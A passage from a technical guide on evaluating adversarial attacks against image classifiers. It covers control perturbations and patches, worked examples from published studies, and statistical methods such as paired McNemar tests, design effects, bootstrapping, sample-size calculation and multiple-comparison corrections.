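The evaluator can also swap the perturbations among the images, so that each image receives one computed for a different image. The perturbations keep their size, their texture and any patterns that exploit this particular classifier, and lose only their match to the image. If accuracy recovers, the attack depends on that match, and the typical texture of adversarial perturbations can't explain the errors.

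If accuracy stays low when perturbations are exchanged between images, the result is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have found a pattern that fools the classifier on almost any image. Such a pattern is a stronger attack rather than a harmless change, so an exchanged perturbation is a control only for the claim that the attack is tailored to each image. For a targeted attack, the evaluator should exchange perturbations between images with different target labels. Otherwise, the exchanged perturbation may keep producing the label being counted.

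Clipping can leave the adversarial and harmless perturbations with different sizes. For example, a perturbation computed for a dark photograph may brighten many pixels. If it is added to a photograph of snow, where those pixels are already close to the maximum, clipping removes most of the change. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by compressing every image's pixel values into the range from 40 to 215 before adding a perturbation, which lowers the contrast equally in every arm. Without such a step, the evaluator should measure the size of the change again after clipping.

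They also kept only images whose adversarial versions had fooled all ten networks. Selecting images this way does not harm the comparison as long as every arm uses the same images.

### Shuffling the change that compression makes

Shuffling can also test a transformation. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found that compression often undid small perturbations, and asked whether any disturbance of the same size would do the same. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, using the fast method with a cap of 1 step. They saved each adversarial image as a JPEG at quality 75, calculated how much this changed each pixel value, shuffled those changes and added them to the adversarial image from before compression.

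| Image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 58% |
| Adversarial, cap 1 | 23% |
| Adversarial, then compressed | 48% |
| Adversarial, plus the shuffled change | 7% |

Compression restored 25 of the 35 lost points, while applying the same differences in random places made accuracy worse. So the recovery depended on where compression changed the image, not just on how much. With a cap of 5, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and with a cap of 10, only from 9% to 17%.

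However, compression makes most of its changes in busy parts of a picture, where they do little damage, while shuffling spreads them over smooth areas too. The shuffled change used as a control may therefore have spoiled the picture as well as broken the attacker's pattern. Adding it to clean images would have shown how much harm it does alone, but Dziugaite and colleagues don't report this test.

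### Grey, black and white patches

An adversarial patch may cause a misclassification just by covering part of the image. To rule this out, the evaluator uses a plain or randomly coloured patch of the same shape, pasted at the same position, as a control. If the test transforms only the patch, the evaluator rotates and scales the control in the same way.

The position of a patch matters as much as its area. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes tests in which black patches and patches of random noise had no effect at any size when they lay on the background. Over the foreground, black patches did more harm than either noise or an unrelated sign. Comparing the optimised patches with noise alone would therefore have attributed to optimisation some damage that a plain black patch also causes. Two or three plain patches and several random ones are worth trying,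 since a single random patch may be unusually harmful or harmless. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that control patches generally left detection accuracy higher than optimised ones did, and concludes that occlusion and placement were not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) object to subtracting the control's failures. They tested eleven models that draw a box around a person in a photograph, with a patch pasted over the person's middle. They argue that the raw success rate overstates the attack's effect because a grey patch also causes failures, but that subtracting those failures can understate the effect when there are many of them. They instead measure how often the adversarial patch succeeds on the images where the model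 still finds the person behind the grey patch.

Suppose the grey patch makes the model misclassify 40 images out of 100, and the adversarial patch makes it misclassify 70, including those same 40. Subtracting the two rates gives 30 percentage points. Liang and colleagues' measure counts only the 60 images that the model still classifies correctly with the grey patch, so it gives 30 out of 60, or 50%. This conditional rate is fairer for comparing models, because covering part of an image harms some models more than others.

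The conditional rate has the filtering flaw described earlier. In the 500-image example, suppose the classifier in the adversarial arm gets 32 of the 400 images it classified correctly in the control arm wrong, and 12 of the other 100 right. The conditional rate is then 8%, twice the specific effect. The lowest conditional rate among the eleven models was 9.2%, for MiniCPM-V 4.6, a small vision-language model. Testing a white patch on the images this model classified correctly with the grey patch would show how much of that 9.2% comes from any change in the patch's content, adversarial or not.

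### A vase behind a square of paper

*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, 2020) compared optimised patches with blank paper in front of a real camera. The patches were meant to hide a green vase from YOLOv2, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture. The researchers fixed each two-inch square patch to a sheet of Plexiglas between the camera and the vase. They combined five distances, two patch positions and two light bulbs to make 20 scenes, and captured 500 frames of each scene with each patch.

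Their score averages, over the set of scenes $E$, the drop in the share of frames with a detection:

$$S(P,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{f_{\varnothing,e}-f_{P,e}}{n}.$$

Here $f_{\varnothing,e}$ is the number of detections in scene $e$ without a patch, $f_{P,e}$ is the number with patch $P$, and $n$ is 500. A score of 1 means the detector always found the vase without the patch and never with it. The last two columns of the table follow from the published scores and counts.

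| Patch | Score, all 20 scenes | Difference from white paper | Score without the 1-inch scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 0.241 | – | 0.50 |
| ImageNet (O) | 0.135 | −0.106 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet (C×O) | 0.424 | 0.183 | 0.66 |
| Composite (C×O) | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.68 |

The letters name the quantity that the optimiser minimised. O is the detector's confidence that any object is present, and C×O is that confidence multiplied by the probability of "vase". The "Composite" patch used a larger set of training images.

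One of the three optimised patches hid the vase less well than a blank sheet of white paper did. Without the blank sheet for comparison, a reader would probably conclude that all three patches work and that this one is just weak. Much of the sheet's success comes from blocking the view of the vase, which looks so small at 20 inches that the sheet covers most of it.

The scores also depend on some odd scenes. With the vase 1 inch behind the Plexiglas and no patch, the detector found it in 182 of 500 frames under the halogen bulb and in none under the LED. With white paper in front, it found the vase in at least 479 frames in every 1-inch scene. The paper helped the detector in these scenes, which lowered the paper's average score. Leaving them out doubles that score and cuts the best patch's lead over the paper from 0.295 to about 0.175. One patch's detection count is also too high, because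 the detector drew two boxes around the vase, giving 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting the frames with a detection instead would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to at least 0.469.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded the scenes without a patch only with the vase in the centre, and reused those counts as the baseline for the right-hand placement. If the detector finds a vase less easily on one side, half of the baselines are wrong. But this error shifts all four scores by the same amount, so it disappears when one patch's score is subtracted from another's. The comparison with white paper is therefore more trustworthy than any single score. Its effective sample is still only 20 scenes, because 500 frames of a motionless vase are nearly identical. The researchers' own analysis also found none of the four scores significantly different from zero.

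### Ten patches and 127 classifiers

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, which mapped patch success by position, took its patches from a larger comparison, *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022). Pintor, Angioni and colleagues made ten patches, each 50 pixels square and with its own target class, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". They optimised each patch against AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet together, using 20 training images, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre. They then pasted each patch, with a new random rotation and shift, onto the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested 127 classifiers on the resulting 50,000 images. The rotation and shift apply only to the patch, so the baseline is accuracy on the untouched photographs.

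| Classifier | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, with patch | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Network trained on far more images | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The SqueezeNet result hardly needs a control, because SqueezeNet gave the attacker's label 61% of the time, and merely covering part of a photograph does not make a classifier answer "banana" or "sock" depending on the patch. Other errors made up 29.6% of its answers, less than the 42% it got wrong without a patch.

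The adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had learned from attacked images, lost 13 percentage points of accuracy but gave the attacker's label only 0.5% of the time. Even if it would otherwise have classified all of those images correctly, they explain only 0.5 points of the loss. The patch covers about 5% of the image, near the middle, where photographers usually put the subject. The other 12.5 points could all come from this covering, or from the optimised texture if it confuses the network without steering it to the target. The network trained on far more images lost only 6.4 points to the same patches, so a square of this size doesn't necessarily lower a good classifier's accuracy by 13 points. However, a weaker classifier may depend more on the part that the patch hides.

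Pintor and colleagues also tested randomly generated patches on the classifiers. Accuracy with a random patch closely followed a straight line when plotted against clean accuracy, while results with optimised patches were more widely scattered around the line. The adversarially trained networks kept more of their accuracy under optimised patches than the line predicts, as would be expected if the optimised content had little effect on them and most of their loss came from the patch covering part of the image. But the researchers show the comparison only as a plot, without figures for each network, so the 13 points can't be split as the 6 points were in the example. If random patches lowered this network's accuracy to 51%, the specific effect would be 1.5 points, and if they lowered it only to 60%, it would be 10.5.

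Pintor and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches cause untargeted errors in robust networks, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that the patches' adversarial content causes those errors. The content may have some influence, since the target was among this network's ten most likely labels for 5.1% of the images, against 1% for ten labels picked at random. However, a network might also rank "plate" or "sock" highly when an image contains a small coloured square that nobody had optimised. Only the target rate under random patches would settle whether this explains the result.

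### Comparing patches in the same place

*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a random patch beside those for the optimised one. The researchers attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pole and so on. The usual score for this task is mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. The patch covered 1.9% of the picture. The researchers optimised it on the first and last networks in the table.

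| Network | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.730 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.604 |
| SegFormer | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.678 |

The random patch lowered each network's score by less than 0.01, while the optimised patch lowered it by 0.065 to 0.15. Covering part of the image therefore explains very little of the optimised patch's effect, and the result holds on four networks that the attacker had not used.

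How much of the rest comes from the optimised pattern depends on where the random patch was. The researchers normally place the optimised patch where SegFormer is least certain, mostly around poles, but do not state whether they put the random patch there too. In a separate test of positions, PIDNet-S scored 0.813 with the optimised patch at a random position. If the random patch was also at a random position, the pattern would account for only 0.05 of that network's 0.135 gap, and the choice of position would account for the remainder. An attacker can choose a good position, but the random patch has to be in the same position for the comparison to isolate the effect of the pattern.

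### A photograph of the target object

For a targeted patch, the target label may also be correct. If a patch aimed at "toaster" looks like a toaster, a picture of a dog with the patch in it arguably shows both. The control is a photograph of a real toaster, pasted at the same size and in the same positions, which keeps the covered area and the presence of the target class the same.

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, used this control for ten randomly chosen target classes. They put patches of several sizes at random positions on test photographs, excluding photographs of the target class, and compared the patches' success with that of an ordinary photograph of the target. Their patches and those made by an older method both did better than the ordinary photograph, so the optimised patterns influenced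 the classifier more than a picture of the target did.

This control works better for the target rate than for accuracy. A large, clear photograph of a toaster will quite often make a classifier output "toaster", which is reasonable, so subtracting those cases from the accuracy drop would treat a sensible label as harmless damage. The result also depends on the choice of photograph, so a fair comparison needs several pictures of each object.

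### When no control matches exactly

One objection to these controls is that each differs from the adversarial perturbation in more than one way. Noise is finer-grained, a shuffled perturbation loses its shapes, and a flipped one no longer follows the outlines in the picture. Elsayed and colleagues informally observed that their perturbations often disrupted the edges of objects. Such damage might harm recognition even if it were not designed to fool a network, and flipping the perturbation would remove that damage along with the attack.

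The objection is correct, and no control can remove it completely, because a control that matched the adversarial perturbation in every respect would be that same perturbation. But the evaluator can use several controls that fail in different ways. To test for edge damage, the evaluator can blur each image slightly, take the difference from the original and scale it to the size of the adversarial perturbation. This control follows the outlines in the image but is made without using the classifier. In the example, the results might be as follows.

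| Control | Correct out of 500 | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 408 | 5.6 points |
| Shuffled perturbation | 407 | 5.4 points |
| Flipped perturbation | 400 | 4.0 points |
| Scaled blur | 398 | 3.6 points |
| Perturbation from another image | 394 | 2.8 points |

Accuracy is lower with the adversarial perturbation than with each of the controls that share its size, colours, texture or damage to edges, so the difference is hard to attribute to any one of those features. The features might do more harm together than separately, but the evaluator can test that narrower claim with another control.

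Flipping the perturbation causes 7 more errors than shuffling it, which suggests that its shapes and blotches cause some errors by themselves. The perturbation from another image causes 6 more errors than flipping, and in those cases the classifier may really be fooled, by a pattern that works on many images. Differences of 6 or 7 images in 500 are small enough to be chance.

The evaluator should name the main control before running the test. Otherwise, they could choose among the five controls to report an effect as large as 5.6 points or as small as 2.8. For a perturbation spread over the whole image, the best control is usually the flipped version, because it survives shrinking and blurring about as well as the original. For a patch, the best control is the plain patch that does the most harm in the same position, which the evaluator can find beforehand using images outside the test set.

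## Telling an effect from chance

In the invented example, the perturbation effect is 30 images in 500, or 6 percentage points. The evaluator needs to know how likely a gap of that size is to arise by chance, and how far the estimate could be from the result of a much larger test.

### Paired and unpaired tests

The classifier gets both copies right or both wrong on 450 of the images, so these don't show whether it does better on clean or perturbed copies. The evidence comes from the 50 discordant pairs, where it gets only the clean copy right in 40 and only the perturbed copy right in 10.

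McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures whether such a split is too uneven to be luck. If the perturbation did no net harm, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the 40 pairs that count against the perturbed arm and $c$ the 10 that count in its favour. The difference between heads and tails in $b+c$ tosses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$, so

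$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 4.2.$$

By chance alone, $z$ falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of tests, the usual threshold for calling a result significant. It falls beyond 4.2 in either direction in about 2 of every 100,000 tests.

An interval is more useful than the test, because it also gives the likely size of the effect. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

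$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{50-\frac{900}{500}}\approx 1.4\%.$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way from 6 points gives a 95% interval of 3.3 to 8.7 points.

Someone who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat the arms as unrelated sets of images. The standard error would then be $\sqrt{0.82\times0.18/500+0.76\times0.24/500}$, or about 2.6 points, and $z$ would be about 2.3. This is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than in the paired test because the unpaired test counts differences in difficulty between images as noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about testing language models and recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions. In the example, pairing removes 71% of the variance, so an unpaired test would need about 1,700 images in each arm to match it.

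The difference between the adversarial arm and the control arm, which has the flipped perturbation, is significant only in a paired test. The classifier labels only the control copy correctly for 32 images, and only the adversarial copy correctly for 12. The paired test therefore gives $z=20/\sqrt{44}\approx3.0$, with an interval for the specific effect of 1.4 to 6.6 points. The unpaired test gives $z\approx1.5$, so an evaluator who used it would have reported no significant difference between the adversarial perturbation and the harmless flipped one.

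The evaluator has to compare the adversarial and control arms directly. Testing each against the clean arm isn't enough to show a specific effect, even if the adversarial result is significant and the control result isn't. An attack that lowers accuracy by 5 points and a control that lowers it by 3 could easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, even though the 2-point difference between them might be due to chance.

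### Exact tests and swapped arms

The formula for $z$ replaces the coin-toss distribution with a smooth normal curve, which fits badly when there are few tosses. An exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities themselves. For the control comparison, it gives the chance that 44 tosses split at least as unevenly as 32 to 12:

$$p=2\sum_{j=0}^{12}\binom{44}{j}\frac{1}{2^{44}}\approx0.0037.$$

According to *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests*, researchers usually use the exact version when there are fewer than about 20 discordant pairs. But Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and concluded that the exact test is too conservative, so it misses real effects more often than necessary. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of a split exactly as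 uneven as the observed one. Here it gives a p-value of 0.0025, close to the 0.0026 calculated from $z$.

The choice between the exact and mid-p tests hardly matters with 44 discordant pairs, but it can change the conclusion when there are few. With five pairs that all go against the perturbation, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 and the mid-p test gives 0.031, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level. The evaluator should therefore choose the test before counting the pairs.

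McNemar's test needs one result per image in each arm. With 20 draws per image, the evaluator instead gets one proportion per arm for each image. Suppose the classifier is right on 18 of an image's 20 draws in the clean arm and on 12 of the same 20 in the perturbed arm, a difference of 0.3. If the perturbation had no effect, the arm labels would be arbitrary for this image, and swapping them would change the difference to −0.3.

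In a permutation test, the program swaps each image's two arms with probability 1/2, then averages the differences over all the images. It repeats this 10,000 times. If 40 of the shuffled averages are at least as far from zero as the real one, then $p=(40+1)/(10{,}000+1)\approx0.004$. The 1 added to the top and bottom counts the real arrangement, so $p$ can never be zero.

The program has to swap all 20 draws of an image together. If it flipped a separate coin for each draw, it would treat the draws as independent, and the shuffled averages would cluster too tightly around zero. With one draw per image, the permutation test gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test, apart from the randomness of the shuffling, because swapping two identical results changes nothing.

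### A million classifications

Athalye and colleagues measured 70.0% accuracy on their original images, using 1,000 random transformations of each of 1,000 images. If those million results were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.05 percentage points. But the failures were concentrated in certain images, so another transformation of the same image adds less information than a new image would.

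The published standard deviation of 36.4% shows how much less. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy on image $i$ over all possible draws, with mean $\mu$ across images. The variance of $p_i$ across images is $0.364^2\approx0.1325$. Two different draws of one image have only $p_i$ in common, so their covariance equals the variance of $p_i$. Dividing by the variance of a single result, $\mu(1-\mu)$, gives the correlation between two draws of the same image:

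$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\mu(1-\mu)}=\frac{0.1325}{0.21}\approx0.63.$$

Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview many people in the same village. They divide the number of results by the design effect, $1+(K-1)\rho$, where $K$ is the number of results per group. For Athalye and colleagues' test, the design effect is $1+999\times0.63$, or about 630, so the million classifications estimate accuracy only as precisely as about 1,600 independent ones would. The standard error is 1.15 points, 25 times what it would be if all the classifications were independent.

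This error does not undermine their conclusion, because the perturbations lowered accuracy by 69 points, but it would matter a lot if the effect were 2 points. Milder versions of the error occur in tests of language models, when a benchmark has several questions about each passage. On one such benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

The standard error of 1.15 points applies to a claim about other images like these. If the claim covers only these 1,000 images, the draws are the only source of chance and the standard error falls to about 0.03 points. A company that wants to protect ten particular logos could reasonably make the narrower claim, but readers will assume the broader one for a sample of ImageNet photographs.

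### More images or more draws

For $n$ images with $K$ draws each, the variance of the measured baseline is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ between images and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between draws of the same image. More images shrink both terms, while more draws shrink only the second. Athalye and colleagues' figures give $\sigma_b^2=0.1325$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.0775$.

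| Images | Draws per image | Classifications | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.45 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.18 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.15 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.72 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.46 points |

Going from one draw to ten reduces the standard error by less than a fifth, and the next 990 draws barely reduce it further. However, they measure each image's own accuracy and target rate precisely.

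Extra draws usually help more when the evaluator wants the perturbation effect, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between images. Let $d_{ik}=c_{ik}-a_{ik}$ be the difference between the clean and perturbed results for image $i$ under draw $k$. The variance of the average difference has the same form, with $\omega^2$ for the variance of the true effect between images and $\tau^2$ for the average variance between draws within an image:

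$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\tau^2}{K}\right).$$

Miller gives an equivalent formula for two language models, but adds up each model's random variation because separate runs are independent. Here the two arms share their draws, so their variation is correlated, and the evaluator should estimate $\tau^2$ from the differences by computing the variance of $d_{ik}$ over each image's draws and averaging over images. Subtracting $\tau^2/K$ from the variance of the image averages then gives $\omega^2$.

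Estimating $\omega^2$ and $\tau^2$ separately takes at least two draws per image, because one draw gives only their total, which is about 0.096 in the example. Suppose a pilot with two draws per image estimates $\omega^2=0.030$ and $\tau^2=0.066$. The standard error for 500 images would then fall from 1.4 percentage points with one draw to 0.93 with five and 0.82 with twenty, and no number of draws could reduce it below 0.77.

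The best division of effort depends on what an image costs. If preparing one image, including the computation of its perturbation, takes as long as $r$ draws, then the most precise result for a given amount of computing comes from

$$K=\sqrt{r\,\frac{\tau^2}{\omega^2}}$$

draws per image. An attack optimised over random transformations may need hundreds of passes through the classifier. With $r=200$, the pilot figures give $K\approx21$. If someone has already computed a perturbation for every image, $r$ might be close to 1, and then one or two draws are enough and the evaluator should use as many images as possible. When the supply of images is fixed, it makes sense to add draws until $\tau^2/K$ is small beside $\omega^2$, and to stop there.

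### Resampling whole images

If every image has the same number of draws, the evaluator can average each image's differences and apply the usual standard error formula to those averages. Other measures are less convenient. For example, the corrected destruction rate is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary by chance.

A bootstrap gives an interval for such measures without a new formula. The program picks 500 images at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats. It keeps each chosen image's results from every arm and draw together, then recalculates the measure. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the formula gives nearly the same answer.

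Resampling single classifications would repeat the error of treating the million results as independent. Resampling single images would make the same error when several images come from a common source. Sitawarin and colleagues made 440 perturbed pictures from 22 photographs of signs, so the program should resample the photographs and keep all 20 versions of each together.

Twenty-two is also few enough for the interval to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) responded to Miller in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating tests whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and the standard adjustment for grouped questions did not fix the problem in small samples.

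They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumed spread of possible accuracies and update it with the results. Their main simulations favoured this method by drawing the true accuracies from the same spread it assumed. When they varied the spread, it still generally did no worse than the usual interval. For a single proportion they also recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. The Wilson interval matters most for target rates near zero. If the classifier never gives the attacker's label to 100 clean images, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

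### One patch on many photographs

When the perturbation is a universal patch, meant to work on any photograph, these calculations leave out the chance variation between runs of the optimiser. If the evaluator optimises one patch and pastes it onto 500 photographs, a narrow interval indicates that this patch would have a similar effect on other photographs. It can't show how well another patch made by the same method would work, because all the results come from a single run.

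Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar effect in a mathematics benchmark for language models, where each template generates many variants of one problem. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

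A bootstrap over the ten templates raised that to 85%. On a programming benchmark whose tasks come from different software projects, the bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because resampling a single project returns the same project every time. The bootstrap fails for the same reason when there is only one patch.

The remedy is to optimise several patches independently, from different random starting points and different training photographs. Successive versions saved during one run of the optimiser don't count as independent. Suppose the evaluator makes five patches, tests each on its own 500 photographs, and finds effects of 2, 9, 4, 12 and 3 points. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 4.3, so the standard error for the method is $4.3/\sqrt5\approx1.9$ points. With only five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78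 standard errors each way, from 0.7 to 11.3 points. If the single-patch test had a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the example, its interval would be about half as wide, but it would cover only the effect of that patch.

More photographs would hardly narrow the wider interval, because most of the spread comes from real differences between the patches. The choice of target class can matter even more, as it did in Lennon and colleagues' rotation test. A general claim about the method therefore needs a new, randomly chosen target class for each patch.

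When there are too few sources, Qiu estimates the variation between them from earlier results and widens the interval to match. An evaluator with one new patch could do the same if the method's inventors had published results for a dozen others. Qiu warns that an estimate made with one model may not suit another. Likewise, an estimate from patches tested on one classifier may not suit a different classifier.

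### How many images a test needs

Before running the test, the evaluator can work out how many images it takes to detect an effect worth knowing about. Let $\delta$ be the smallest such effect. Miller's formula, rewritten for shared draws, is

$$n=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2+\tau^2/K}{\delta^2}.$$

The first $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% threshold. The second is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means that four tests in five would find a true effect of size $\delta$ significant. With one draw per image, $\omega^2+\tau^2$ equals $\psi-\delta^2$, where $\psi$ is the share of images that form discordant pairs. To detect 3 points when 15% of pairs are discordant, the evaluator needs

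$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.15-0.03^2}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}300$$

images. An effect of 6 points would need only about 320. If a third of the variance in the 3-point case lies between images and the rest between draws, five draws per image reduce 1,300 images to about 610.

The free program G*Power does this calculation for the exact test. As *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains, the user enters the discordant share and an odds ratio. Here, 9% of images go from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, so the odds ratio is 1.5.

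The discordant share is hard to guess. It can't be smaller than the difference in accuracy, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its upper limit as $p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2$ for two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. Two arms that fail independently would reach this limit, but arms that share their images and draws should stay below it. For accuracies of 82% and 79%, the lower and upper limits are 3% and 31%, which correspond to about 250 and 2,700 images.

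A pilot narrows this range, but a small pilot does not narrow it much. If 15 of 100 pilot images are discordant, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, which would require from 800 to 2,000 images. The evaluator can count the discordant pairs without looking at which arm was right, so that an encouraging early result does not influence the choice of sample size.

With 500 images instead of 1,300, a true effect of 3 points would reach significance only about 41% of the time. The other 59% of tests would give a nonsignificant result, which is not evidence of no effect, because that requires an equivalence test. With 500 images, an estimate has to exceed about 3.4 points to be significant, so every test that detected the harmful effect would overstate it.

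### The best of twenty useless perturbations

Evaluators usually try more than one perturbation. Suppose they try 20, from different attacks or settings, and all are useless, meaning that as many images go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With 500 images and 15% discordant pairs, each estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the 20 perturbations will appear to lower accuracy by about 3 points. There is also a 40% chance that at least one will appear to cause a significant drop.

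In practice, the 20 estimates share the same clean arm. If that arm happens to score high, all the perturbations look harmful, so the estimates are correlated and differ less. With a correlation of 0.5, the best perturbation would appear to lower the score by about 2.3 points. The evaluator still can't subtract a standard correction, because the bias depends on how much the true effects differ, which nobody knows.

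Holm's correction limits the false alarms. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Suppose four perturbations have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares all four with 0.0125, so only the first passes. Both corrections keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

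When they run very many tests, some researchers accept a few false alarms as long as these are a small share of the findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls that share. In *Models of Computational Profiles*, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) compared a network's internal activity on ordinary and rotated pictures in ten classes of clothing. To correct for multiple tests, they lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 and also applied Benjamini–Hochberg.

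The count $m$ has to include every comparison that could have been reported as the main result, including attacks that the evaluator tried and dropped. A main comparison named in advance needs no correction, and neither does a claim that requires several tests to all succeed. If the evaluator will claim a specific effect only when the attack beats the noise, the shuffled perturbation and the flipped one, then a single failure rules out the claim, so extra tests make a false claim less likely.

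Holm's correction does not change the effect estimates. If the best of 20 candidates is still significant after correction, with an apparent effect of 7 points, its true effect is probably smaller, because it ranked first partly by chance. Retesting it alone, on images and random draws that were not used to choose it, gives an estimate that selection has not inflated. If the candidate has no real effect, the new estimate will be zero on average. For perturbations computed separately for each image, retesting means choosing the attack and its settings on one set of images, then computing and testing new perturbations on another.

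### Thirty comparisons between attacks

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, followed most of these steps. Their attack distributes a fixed total amount of change across each image, up to a limit at each pixel, with more where the classifier is most sensitive. They compared it with three established attacks under the same limits, on ten combinations of a dataset and a classifier trained to resist attacks. They ran all four attacks on the same images within each combination, which gave 30 paired comparisons.

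They used only images that the classifier had already classified correctly. This filtering is harmless here because the images undergo no random transformation. For each comparison, they report the difference in success rate with a 95% interval, and a p-value from the exact McNemar test with Holm's correction across all 30 comparisons. The table shows four of the comparisons, each against the strongest of the three established attacks.

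| Dataset and classifier | Images | Established attack | New attack | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | 6,734 | 30.8% | 33.4% | 2.5 (2.0 to 3.1) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 9,368 | 10.3% | 18.0% | 7.7 (7.2 to 8.2) |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 1,000 | 28.2% | 36.0% | 7.8 (6.0 to 9.6) |
| ImageNet, robust CNN | 1,000 | 37.2% | 54.9% | 17.7 (15.3 to 20.0) |

All 30 differences favour the new attack, and the largest corrected p-value, in the Swin-L row, is about $10^{-18}$. Shirian and Vadaei don't report the discordant counts, but the p-value and the 78-image difference are consistent with a split of 84 to 6. McNemar's test then gives $z\approx8.2$, while an unpaired comparison of 36.0% with 28.2% gives only 3.7. The effects in the second and third rows are almost equal, but the interval from 1,000 images is about three times as wide as the one from the larger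 sample.

They also chose the attack's settings on different images from those used for testing. One setting controls how strongly the attack favours sensitive areas. They tried five values on 100 separate images from each dataset and used the most successful one for every classifier on that dataset. For ImageNet, this was 0.2. In a later check on 500 images, the attack succeeded on 36.8% with 0.2 and 43.0% with 0.75. They kept 0.2, although switching after this check would have raised their reported success. The gap also suggests that 100 images were too few to find the best value.

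The p-values are tiny, but the statistics have limited scope. The main comparisons used one random seed and one start per attack, so the intervals reflect the choice of images but not variation between runs of the optimiser. Holm's correction applies only to the listed comparisons. ℓ1-APGD, an established attack designed for this kind of limit, was not one of the three attacks compared with the new one. In a separate comparison on Swin-L, a version of it adapted to the same limits succeeded on 69.0% of images, against 36.0% for the new attack. Shirian and Vadaei report this result and claim only to improve on the three attacks they matched.

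## When no effect is found

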